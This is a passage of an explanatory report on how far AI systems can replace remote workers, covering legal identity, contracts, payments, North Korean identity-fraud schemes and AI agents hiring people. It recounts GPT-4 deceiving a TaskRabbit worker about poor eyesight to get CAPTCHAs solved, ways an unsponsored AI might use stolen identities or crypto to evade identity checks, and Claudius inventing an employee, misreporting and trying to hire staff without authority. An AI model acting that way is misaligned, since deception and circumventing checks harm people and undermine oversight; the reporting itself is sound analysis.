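Messaging someone on site also doesn't help when it matters who does the task. The auditor goes to the warehouse because she does not want to rely on the company's own count. An AI auditor could ask the foreman to open a carton and send a photograph, but he would choose the carton and the angle. The audit firm would have to send its own employee, whom the AI could guide by phone.

Knowing the site can help in more ordinary cases. A bookkeeper who has visited the warehouse may remember that the staff stack spare cement behind the mixers, and tell the foreman to look there before accepting his count. An AI that knows the warehouse only from its stock records might accept his first count. It could learn about that spot after one mistake, or from a plan of the building if somebody drew one.

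Goodwill is harder to replace. The retailer expected its engineers to review code when asked, but it did not reward them for writing detailed comments. Emanuel and colleagues argue that social bonds, which coworkers often form face to face, help explain why people invest in one another. An AI should get the same help as the person it replaced if helping is part of a colleague's job, but if the help was a favor, the firm may have to make it a duty and allow time for it. It may have to do the same if a fast AI sends the technician more requests than he has time to answer.

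An AI that replaces a remote worker also needs that worker's on-site colleagues to keep their jobs. If a firm replaces its bookkeeper with an AI and then dismisses the mail clerk because his job is classed as teleworkable too, nobody is left to scan the invoices for the AI.

An AI that isn't acting on anyone's behalf has no colleagues on site. A technician or foreman has little reason to answer its messages, and the technician may not be allowed to touch a server for a stranger, so even the small physical tasks in a fully remote job may not get done.

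## How far can an AI act without a legal identity or a bank account?

US employers must check every new employee's identity and right to work, so the bookkeeper had to prove who she was when the wholesaler hired her. Her bank also checked her identity when she opened the account that receives her wages. She has hardly thought about either check since. An AI that takes over her work faces the same checks, and others that come with contracts, licences, taxes and lawsuits, but it has no legal identity of its own.

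### Getting hired and opening an account

A firm that gives the bookkeeper's work to an AI pays a software company and creates a login. It doesn't legally hire the AI, so nobody has to check identity papers. This makes a sponsored AI easier to take on than the bookkeeper was.

An AI acting on no one's behalf could apply for a job while posing as a person, but the employer would ask for documents, and the AI would need forged ones or someone else's. It could also offer its services openly as software. Customers would then want to know who was selling the service and whom to hold responsible if it failed.

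Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a check known as "know your customer". A person typically gives a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and a company usually has to name the people who own or control it. The wholesaler has already passed this check, so a sponsored AI can use the firm's existing account. An AI without a sponsor could fill in the application form, but not truthfully, because it has no date of birth.

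### Signing a contract

Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper orders 200 bags of cement on a supplier's website, and the supplier's software accepts the order. The wholesaler and the supplier now have a contract, although no person at the supplier has seen the order. They still have a contract if an AI places the order instead.

US states let software form contracts on behalf of its users long before today's AI. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* allows two parties to form a contract through their electronic agents, even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. An individual can also form a contract by dealing with a program, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase and is free not to click. The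 Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions* contains almost the same rules because both states adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999.

These rules concern only whether a contract exists, and ordinary contract law still determines its terms. If the AI orders 20,000 bags by mistake, the wholesaler can't deny that the contract exists merely because nobody read the order, but it can raise any defence that would apply to a human clerk's typing error.

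The Arizona rule refers to electronic agents "of the parties", so each program must have a party behind it. American law has generally treated a program as an instrument of its user, who bears the consequences even when the program malfunctions unexpectedly. This works well for a sponsored AI, whose orders bind the wholesaler just as the bookkeeper's did.

An AI that acts for no person or organization might still buy things, because a seller who is paid in advance may never need to enforce anything. Having no one to hold responsible matters more when one side has to rely on a promise. A supplier who delivers cement in March and expects payment in April needs someone to pursue if the money does not come, and so does a landlord or a lender. Such an AI would therefore find it easier to make small, immediate purchases than to rent a warehouse or buy on credit.

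### Licences, taxes and lawsuits

Bookkeepers generally don't need a licence, but an accountant who signs an audit report does. A licensed accountant can have an AI do much of the work, then review and sign it. The AI can speed up her work only until reviewing takes up all her time. So a sponsor is little help with licensed work unless it has a licensed person available.

An AI without a sponsor cannot hold a mental health professional's licence. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a bill that would stop developers from presenting AI as a service that can provide therapy. The bill's sponsor, Patty Lewis, compared this to the existing rule against people falsely advertising themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

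Taxes are simple for the sponsored AI because it earns nothing. The wholesaler stops withholding tax from the bookkeeper's wages, records what it pays for the software as an expense, and pays tax on its own profit. An AI without a sponsor has no taxpayer number. Business customers often need one for their records before they pay a contractor, so the AI could lose work even if no tax authority noticed it.

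The sponsor also faces any lawsuits. If the AI sends a supplier's money to the wrong account, the supplier can sue the wholesaler. Several legislators want to stop firms and individuals from avoiding responsibility by blaming software. A second Missouri bill would make the owner or user responsible for any harm an AI causes. A Kentucky lawmaker wants to prevent people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI to commit the crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

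Nobody can sue an AI that has no sponsor. Anyone it harmed would have to look for its developer or whoever runs the server instead. This gives people a good reason not to deal with the AI. A remote bookkeeper, by contrast, can get a car loan partly because the lender could take her to court.

### Whether an AI can be a legal person

The law could in principle make an AI a legal person, which is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on state bills, explains that corporations are legal persons. They can own property, sign contracts and answer for harm, although they cannot vote. AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, and some states have passed laws to keep it that way.

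Several US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Tennessee's governor signed a bill excluding AI from the definition of a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and that Utah's adds plants and the weather.

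Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills since 2022, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts only these four as passed. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 to 2 in March 2026. KGOU's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that nearly all of the state's attempts to regulate AI had stalled by June. The chair of the Ohio House technology committee said in November 2026 that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

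These laws change little for an AI now, because it couldn't open a bank account in its own name in the other forty-six states either. Their main effect would be to stop courts from extending personhood to AI later. Supporters want to prevent companies from shifting blame onto their software, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that courts can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. It also says scholars disagree about whether personhood would make AI safer. Some think an AI with its own property and liabilities would have a reason to behave well, but that property could also help it build up resources and power.

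### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software can get most of what legal personhood offers without any new law. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a type of American business whose owners have great freedom to decide how it runs. An LLC is a legal person, so a program that controls one can, in practice, own property, enter contracts, sue and be sued through it.

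In this technique, a founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company's decisions, under which the company does whatever a particular program determines. Finally, the founder leaves, and the company continues with no members. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) adds that the founder can be a human or another legal person, and that the program need not be intelligent.

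Suppose the wholesaler's owner retires and does this with his firm instead of closing it. The AI keeps the firm's name, its stock of cement and perhaps its foreman, who now works for a company with no human owner. The firm would still be the AI's sponsor, but nobody would be left in it to give the AI instructions.

Some critics object that Bayern's technique may not work, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days. Two LLCs that own each other might avoid this, since each would have a non-human member, but a court could reject the arrangement as a sham. Bayern was interpreting statutes written with human owners in mind, and claimed only that they "appear to permit" companies without members (Bayern 2016).

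In practice, a company needs people even if the law doesn't require it to have members. The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* points out that someone still has to sign the formation documents and serve as the registered agent, who receives legal papers on the company's behalf. It also raises the question of who would respond to a subpoena, and whom the company would name as its owner under anti-money-laundering rules. A company that applies for a federal tax number also has to name an individual who controls it. If the retired owner left his name on the bank's records, the AI could keep using the account only until the bank asked him to confirm his details.

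Others accept that the technique might work but object to the result. One early reader suggested that human survival might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and their recommendations include control by natural persons (human beings). The economist Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank is concerned with who pays for harm. In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, he argues that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could spread one business across many of them and leave little money in each. Requiring every company to hold some capital would then be ineffective. Many of the companies would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

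Laws against AI personhood do not obviously block Bayern's technique, in which software runs an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person. An Oklahoma bill would deny personhood to AI but expressly leave the legal status of corporations alone, according to a summary on BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Missouri's bill comes closer to blocking the technique because it would bar an AI from serving as a company's manager or director.

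The memberless company would help an AI most with contracts, property and lawsuits, and least with banking. Even if courts accepted such a company, an AI acting on no one's behalf would first need a willing person or existing company to found it. The new company could then found others by itself, because any legal person can be the founder in Bayern's scheme.

### Payments through a verified customer

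In 2025 and 2026, payment companies made it easier for AI agents to spend money, but only money that belongs to somebody the companies have identified. PYMNTS's *Visa, Mastercard, PayPal Fuel Agentic AI Commerce Boom* explains that Visa and Mastercard give the agent a token, a substitute number linked to the customer's real card. The agent pays with the token and never handles the card number. Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, lets customers limit what the agent may buy.

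Mastercard has extended this to small automatic payments between machines. Organizations can verify an agent and set a spending limit that software enforces, according to Biometric Update's *Mastercard’s AP4M enables small agentic payments at machine speed and scale*. The wholesaler could, for instance, let its AI spend up to $200 a day on courier services and require the owner's approval for anything above that.

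The companies have also begun to settle what happens when an agent buys the wrong thing. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a system that lets any party challenge a transaction it did not authorize. PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* quotes Mastercard's head, Michael Miebach, as saying "it's early days" for this kind of commerce. American Express has promised to back purchases made by agents registered with it, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*.

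All these schemes depend on a customer who has already passed an identity check. Visa's *Agentic commerce digitizing payments execution* states that someone must verify identity and explicitly delegate authority before software pays on anyone's behalf. This arrangement helps an AI with a sponsor a great deal, but an AI acting for nobody has no card to link a token to.

Even sponsored agents have not bought much through chat so far. OpenAI's Instant Checkout feature let people pay for goods inside ChatGPT, but the company scaled it back in March 2026. Forkast, a news site, reported that only about twelve merchants from the shopping platform Shopify had gone live, and that shoppers completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate on merchants' own sites.

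### Wallets that need no name

An AI can hold money in cryptocurrency without passing an identity check. A wallet consists mainly of a public address, to which anyone can send funds, and a secret key that authorizes payments from it. A program can generate both in a moment without involving a bank, and the network processes a valid payment whether a person or a program signed it.

Software firms have built payment systems on this basis. The best documented is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed to let one program pay another for data or computing. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, x402 handled about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions after its launch in May 2025, or about 14 cents per transaction. Stripe and Tempo launched a second system, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March 2026 with contributions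 from Visa.

Visa adjusted the x402 total and sells competing services, so the figure is not a neutral count. It also does not show how many of the paying programs had owners, though most probably did, since somebody had to put money in their wallets. Still, an AI with a funded wallet can already use x402 to buy some of what it needs to keep running, in payments too small for either side to bother with a contract. It could also pay people through the online marketplaces where agents post jobs.

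The AI would have more trouble converting its cryptocurrency into dollars, because exchanges generally have to check their customers' identities, as do the banks that receive the dollars. An AI can avoid these checks only by dealing with sellers who accept cryptocurrency directly, or by finding a person to make the exchange. It could not pay a landlord who wants rent by bank transfer unless someone helped.

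The money in an AI's crypto wallet could also be seized. In 2025 the US government seized more than $15 million in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar that it said North Korean hackers had stolen. A human owner can contest such a seizure in court, but an AI with no legal standing cannot.

### Skilled workers without a usable identity

North Korean remote workers have faced much the same problem as an AI without a legal identity. North Korea has sent thousands of programmers abroad to earn money for its government through remote work. They can do the jobs, but sanctions bar US companies from employing them, so they have applied under other people's names, with help from people in the United States.

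CrowdStrike, a security company that assisted the FBI, says that helpers in the United States solve "physical, financial, and legal" problems that North Korea's remote workers cannot easily overcome from abroad (quoted in Help Net Security, *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026). The helpers receive equipment, handle pay and provide an identity that an employer will accept. An AI acting for nobody also lacks a way to receive equipment, handle pay or provide such an identity.

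In the largest case described here, an Arizona woman helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies using 68 stolen identities. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The scheme earned more than the total value of the payments Visa counted on x402.

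In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people over schemes that affected more than 70 companies. Federal agents had searched more than 40 suspected sites in Texas and seized about 187 devices. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that the schemes brought in about $3 million. The Justice Department estimates that North Korean IT workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all such schemes.

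Court records also show roughly what an identity costs. The table compares what helpers received with what their schemes earned, using Justice Department figures from *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, and a November 2025 announcement.

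| Where prosecutors brought the case | Earnings of the scheme | Payments to helpers | Helpers' share | Outcome for helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000, among six people | About 14 percent | 108 and 92 months in prison for two of them |
| Florida | Over $943,000 | $89,000, to one person | About 9 percent | 18 months in prison |
| Tennessee | Over $250,000 | $15,100, to one person | About 6 percent | 18 months in prison |
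| Georgia | About $1.28 million | At least $59,000, among three people | About 5 percent | Guilty pleas |

The shares are rough because several of the figures are minimums and the pay of other accused helpers in the Florida case is missing. All four schemes also ended in prosecution, so they may not be typical. Still, the helpers took well under a fifth of the money, and one of the men in Georgia received only $3,450.

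The need for a legal identity is therefore a barrier, but people can pay to get past it. The North Korean workers needed helpers even with their government's support, and the FBI says that North Korea could not succeed without willing US citizens. Stricter employers did better at keeping the workers out; for example, those in the Arizona scheme applied to two US government agencies, generally without success. But hundreds of ordinary companies hired them, and some schemes lasted for years, including one in Massachusetts that ran from about 2021 until October 2024.

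An AI might have to pay more for human helpers, since new ones may ask for more money as others go to prison. Two helpers were sentenced to 18 months in prison in May 2026, the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months by the Justice Department's count. Getting paid has also become riskier. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accused of laundering the workers' cryptocurrency (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

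North Korea had money, staff and contacts before it recruited helpers, while an AI acting for nobody would have to earn or steal the money for its first payment. It would then have to trust a helper not to keep its wages, since it could hardly report the theft to the police. But an AI could look for helpers all day without tiring, and it wouldn't have to tell them it was an AI. Some safety evaluations test whether AI agents can get past identity checks by themselves.

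An AI could copy itself far more easily than North Korea could train another programmer, but the copies would not come with identities. The Arizona scheme used one stolen identity for every four or five companies, and the Massachusetts scheme used at least 80 identities for a little over 100 companies. At those rates, an unsponsored AI that wanted a thousand copies to hold ordinary remote jobs would need hundreds of identities, as well as people to receive the equipment and pass on the pay, any of whom could report it. A firm that sponsors an AI can run a thousand copies under its own name.

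## Can an AI hire or direct people to do physical work for it?

An AI without a body can find somebody to collect a parcel or fill a shelf for it. A sponsored AI will usually ask the firm's own staff. For example, the AI that replaced the bookkeeper asks the foreman to count the cement. If no colleague is near enough, or if the AI acts for nobody, it has to hire a stranger.

### The gig worker and the CAPTCHA

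The safety report that accompanied GPT-4 in 2023 described the model getting help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. ARC Evals, which ran the test, gives the full sequence in *The TaskRabbit example*, and it is less impressive than the report's excerpt.

The AI agent's instructions were to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves the puzzles (CAPTCHAs) websites use to keep software out. The instructions also supplied a working TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The agent had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text.

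The agent wrote the task description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account about 15 minutes after they started chatting. When the agent tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to give it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

The worker gave his first answer fourteen minutes after the agent asked for help. The site then showed a second puzzle, and he solved that too after hearing the agent's excuse about eyesight. The agent left him a five-star review and added a 10 percent tip to a bill of $28.64. When it went back to enter his answer, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there, so the agent never got into the account.

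GPT-4 wrote a clear request and deflected an awkward question, but the researchers provided the account, the money and the idea of going back to the worker. ARC Evals allowed this help because it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those of current models, and it dropped the practice in later tests. The worker also did everything at a screen, so GPT-4 had hired him to look at something for it, not to do physical work.

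### A website where software hires people

RentAHuman, a site launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical work. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes the steps. A developer connects an agent to the site through an interface made for programs. The agent searches profiles by location and hourly rate, then either messages one person or posts a listing and picks from those who apply. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker sends proof of the work, typically a photo stamped with the time or place, and the agent accepts it.

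The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that early listings included collecting a registered package from a post office and, for $100, holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Semafor, summarizing a WIRED report, mentions an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. It also describes one of the site's clearest examples of an AI acting physically through people, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

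Far more people have offered to work through RentAHuman than agents have sought to hire. *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, from The News International, reports that the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents in its first week. By mid-March, Becher counted more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 listings. The site's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, shows more than 787,000 profiles. All the sign-up totals come from the platform, where creating a profile is free.

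The 11,300 figure probably overstates the number of separate jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. The homepage total that day was 12,049, exactly the number of worker places in those listings. A single listing that offered 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account would have added 500 to the total. If the figures in the press came from the same counter, the site had a few hundred jobs for its half a million people.

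### How much of the work gets done

One of the founders told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by mid-March. Even if that is right, it comes to less than one job for every hundred people who had signed up.

Independent evidence points to a lower number, although it doesn't settle the matter. Of the 303 listings in February, 37 were labelled "completed", but 35 of those had no worker recorded. Posters can close a listing without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but received neither a reply nor payment.

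*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings from a single day at the end of May. RentAHuman had 980 of them, and two rival sites had one between them. Posters had already cancelled more than half of the listings, but this is not a failure rate, because a cancelled listing may still have led to work arranged some other way.

WIRED's Reece Rogers tried the site as a worker for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent approached him even at $5 an hour. He accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each and took a cab to collect them. The contact changed the meeting place during the ride, then told him when he arrived that the flyers weren't ready.

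It is also unclear how much of the work is physical. In February, more than nine in ten listings allowed people to work remotely. In May, coders who read each listing judged that 48.5 percent of the genuine tasks required some physical action. The two figures may not conflict, because someone can photograph a street for an agent without being in a particular city.

### Who is behind the agents

About a third of the February listings, 99 of 303, came through the channels made for programs. Some of these look automated. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another poster told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a person would probably have noticed. But people can use these channels too, and Mehta and Deshkumar do not treat the 99 as the work of independent AI. The site's labels don't help identify AI posters,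 because it marked 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all those who used these channels.

By late May the labels had become somewhat more varied. Of the 779 genuine tasks, 72 were labeled as posted by an agent or bot, and these came from only 20 display names. Three quarters of the 72 required physical action, compared with 45 percent of tasks from posters labeled human. This is what one would expect if agents hire people for things they cannot do themselves. However, YeckehZaare warns that nobody has verified the labels, and a single category, research fieldwork, accounts for much of the difference.

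Whenever someone has checked who was behind an agent on RentAHuman, they have found a business. Every job Rogers tried turned out to be advertising for an AI startup, and he found that founders were closely managing some of the supposedly independent bots. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a legal commentary from July 2026, observes that an agent on the site usually works for the company or developer who connected it. RentAHuman is therefore mainly evidence about agents with a sponsor who opens and funds the account and can step in when a job goes wrong.

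The site might have been easier to use at first for an AI acting on nobody's behalf, because payments in the first week went through cryptocurrency wallets, which need no identity check. By July, JURIST's commentator found that payments went through ordinary cards and bank transfers.

### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude a more continuous job in Project Vend. From spring 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack. When stock ran low, it sent a message and an Andon Labs employee came to restock the shop.

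The shop lost money in its first phase, which Anthropic blames on poor pricing and gullibility more than on anything physical. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts. It turned down an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Claudius also lost track of who was working for it. It reported discussing restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find somebody else to restock the shop. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If a manager relies on a nonexistent colleague to fill the shelves, or wrongly believes it can fill them itself, they will stay empty unless someone corrects it.

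According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools nearly eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase, and the business expanded to New York and London. The most useful changes were mundane. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds. In one message, it reported takings of $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000. It miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64, so the takings figure may also be wrong.

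People did many things that the AI managers had not asked for. Claudius was given no way to pay suppliers, so that a human would check every purchase. One employee stopped it from agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law forbids. Another convinced it that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to reverse the appointment.

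Claudius also tried to hire someone. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ people and that the wage was well below California's legal minimum.

Project Vend is good evidence that an AI can keep a small shop stocked when willing people are available to carry the boxes. It is much weaker evidence that an AI can recruit them, because the people who filled the shelves already worked for the two companies or were helping with the experiment. RentAHuman's founders have tried something closer to recruiting. The *RentAHuman* page by Y Combinator, which invested in the startup, lists an "AI-managed laundromat" among the site's experiments but gives no results.

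### Could AI direction raise physical output before robots do?

The research organization Forethought and others argue that people directed by AI could raise physical output before robots do. General-purpose robots have to be designed, built and paid for, whereas billions of people can already do physical work. If physical work mostly lacks good planning and expert knowledge, AI could supply both through a phone or an earpiece.

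Suppose a man in the wholesaler's yard works an eight-hour shift. He spends five hours loading trucks and three hours looking for goods, waiting for drivers and unloading orders that he loaded by mistake. An AI that planned his day perfectly would free those three hours for loading, so he would load 60 percent more. Better instructions alone could not increase his output further, because he already spends the other five hours lifting.

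The AI could also bring in more people. If the wholesaler has ten people in the yard and ten in the office, and AI takes over the office work, the ten office workers could move to the yard. Twenty people who each load 60 percent more would load 3.2 times as much as before. The office workers would have to be willing to load cement, and the firm would need more forklifts, more trucks and enough customers to buy the extra cement.

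Expert guidance might matter most where the work needs knowledge but little practice. Engineers already give this kind of guidance when they talk technicians through replacing a network card. An AI could do the same for somebody with no training, as long as that person can accurately report what is in front of them. If a beginner mistakenly reports that a half-seated card is fully seated, the AI will look for the fault somewhere else.

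Project Vend fits the argument in one respect. Profits improved mainly because the AI had better information and followed better procedures, while people filled the shelves much as before. Anthropic concluded after the first phase that AI middle managers could plausibly appear soon. But stocking a fridge takes little skill and the shop was tiny, so the project does not show how much AI direction would add in a factory or on a building site.

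### Explaining, checking and waiting

A firm's own driver needs little explanation. If the AI tells him to look at the crushed tiles at the Miller site, he knows which gate to use and which boxes the wholesaler sells. A stranger needs all of this in writing. An AI can write it out with almost no effort, but it has to know what to include. Even the TaskRabbit worker, whose job took a few minutes, had to ask whose email address to use. Rogers's flyer job failed for a more basic reason: the contact sent him to collect flyers that weren't ready.

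Checking the result is harder. The agent in the 2023 test could check its purchase by trying to log in, but an agent that hires someone to put up 100 flyers can't tell from photos of ten whether the other ninety are up. Those who post tasks on RentAHuman try to make up for this by asking for more evidence. In the May sample, 37 percent of tasks asked for photos, 31 percent for something that identified the worker, 27 percent for video, and 19 percent for work or evidence on several separate occasions. Some of these requests are part of the job rather than a check on it, since a task may consist of taking a photo.

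No standard form of proof has emerged. YeckehZaare scored the tasks by how much they demanded, and the 438 highest-scoring tasks contained 154 different combinations of requirements. In effect, each poster sets its own checks, and each worker has to read them. Tasks that demanded more had slightly fewer applicants per place, but the link disappeared after YeckehZaare controlled for how long each listing had been up, so there is no clear sign that heavy demands put people off.

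The agent then has to wait for someone to accept the job and do it. Even with many profiles listed, there isn't a willing person near every job, and only 52 percent of the tasks in May showed any applications. The CAPTCHA expired because the agent, which could type an answer at once, had to wait for a man to look at a picture. For most errands the delay is only annoying, but it matters more when a pipe has burst or a driver is waiting for a signature.

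### One errand, bought two ways

Suppose a builder four miles away complains that some of the wholesaler's tiles arrived crushed, and asks for a refund. Somebody has to go and count the broken boxes. The AI can send the firm's driver or hire a stranger through a site like RentAHuman. All the numbers here are illustrative. The driver costs the firm $32 an hour, and a wrong count costs it $200 in refunds or lost goodwill.

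| | The firm's driver | A hired stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and counting | $24 (45 minutes) | $40 (price offered, including photos) |
| Site's fee | None | $4 |
| Chance of a wrong count that nobody notices | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Expected loss from a wrong count | $4 | $20 |
| Total | $28 | $64 |
| Time until the AI has an answer | 1 hour | 4 hours |

The stranger costs more than twice as much, and nearly half of the $36 difference comes from mistakes the agent cannot see. Hiring another stranger to repeat the count would cost $44 and save at most $20, so it isn't worth it. If a wrong count would cost $2,000, the expected loss from relying on one stranger rises to $200, and a second visit is well worth the $44.

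For distant jobs, hiring a stranger is cheaper than sending the driver. If the builder's site is 200 miles away, the driver needs about seven hours, and sending him costs $228, including the risk of a mistake. A stranger who lives nearby still costs $64. An AI with a sponsor can use the driver for close errands and strangers for distant ones. A single remote worker could have done the same, but few would have had the patience to organize it. An AI without a sponsor pays the stranger's price even for a job across the street.

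If the agent hired the same person every week, that person would become something close to an employee, and the gap would narrow. The agent would no longer have to explain where the gate is, and it would learn how far to trust the person's count.

### Liability and refusal

The example leaves out what happens if the visitor slips on the builder's site. The driver's employer must deal with the injury. A stranger who took the job from an agent may not know whether to turn to the developer, the account holder or the platform, and each may say another is responsible. JURIST adds that the more exactly an agent dictates how to do a task, the stronger the argument that the worker is an employee. An agent that writes very detailed instructions to avoid mistakes could therefore leave its sponsor with an employer's duties.

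A stranger can also refuse a job and lose only the fee, whereas an employee who refuses a reasonable errand may put his job at risk. When Rogers hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing material, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. He found this off-putting and did not make the delivery.

In a large enough market, though, one refusal matters little, because somebody else may accept. One February listing offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to attend job interviews and daily team meetings while posing as somebody else. A related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications. Another, which asked for help with the one-time codes that protect online accounts, drew 79. These applicants might not have gone through with the work, but they applied after reading the description.

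Workers may not know enough to refuse. A commentator in JURIST imagines an agent gathering information on a particular person's daily routine. It pays one worker to note when someone leaves a building, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and no worker sees the others' reports.

Platforms are better placed to refuse, because they see all the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any listing that asks for new accounts or moves the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 of the February listings, and only one of those was harmless. But a careful poster could reword its request or split it up, as in the surveillance example. A platform can also turn away people it has no reason to suspect. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer in Iran,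 signed up as a worker and learned that no jobs were available in his country.

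## Does work that can be done from home match work that software can do?

The jobs people can do from home are mostly the ones researchers consider most exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked occupations by their exposure to remote work and by their exposure to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no connection. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants ranked near the top of both lists, while electricians, janitors and construction laborers ranked near the bottom.

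*Remote Work and AI* (Gallacher 2024), a preliminary draft, found a similar result by comparing Dingel and Neiman's own classification with a score for how much AI applications overlap with the abilities an occupation uses. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, the score accounted for 75 percent of the variation in teleworkability. Across 646 detailed occupations, where scores ran from about −2 to 2, each extra point multiplied the odds that an occupation was teleworkable by about eight.

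Part of this agreement arises because both of Gallacher's measures draw on O*NET. An occupation that O*NET describes mainly as reading and writing will tend to score high on both. Lambert and Schindler took their remote-work measure from Hansen and colleagues' research on job advertisements, so their result probably depends less on shared data.

AI may also help a person do an exposed task rather than replace them. Gallacher found that among detailed occupations with similar exposure, the teleworkable ones scored lower on a measure of how well AI complements the worker. He suggests that software may take over remote customer service completely, whereas a surgeon may use AI to plan an operation and still perform it. The pattern was too weak to detect across the 22 broad occupational groups.

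### Firms that went remote adopted AI sooner

In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) tested whether remote work leads firms to adopt generative AI. He used nearly all full-time job advertisements posted online in the United States. For each firm, he measured the share of its advertisements that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and most of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the share that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024.

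A firm that likes new technology may adopt both remote work and AI, so a simple comparison would mislead. Schubert therefore looked for firms that had adopted remote work because of outside pressure. Suppose two insurers have similar jobs and technology, but one recruits in a city where most other employers can let people work from home. That insurer has to offer remote work too, or it will lose staff. If it later adopts more AI than the other insurer, remote work is a likely reason.

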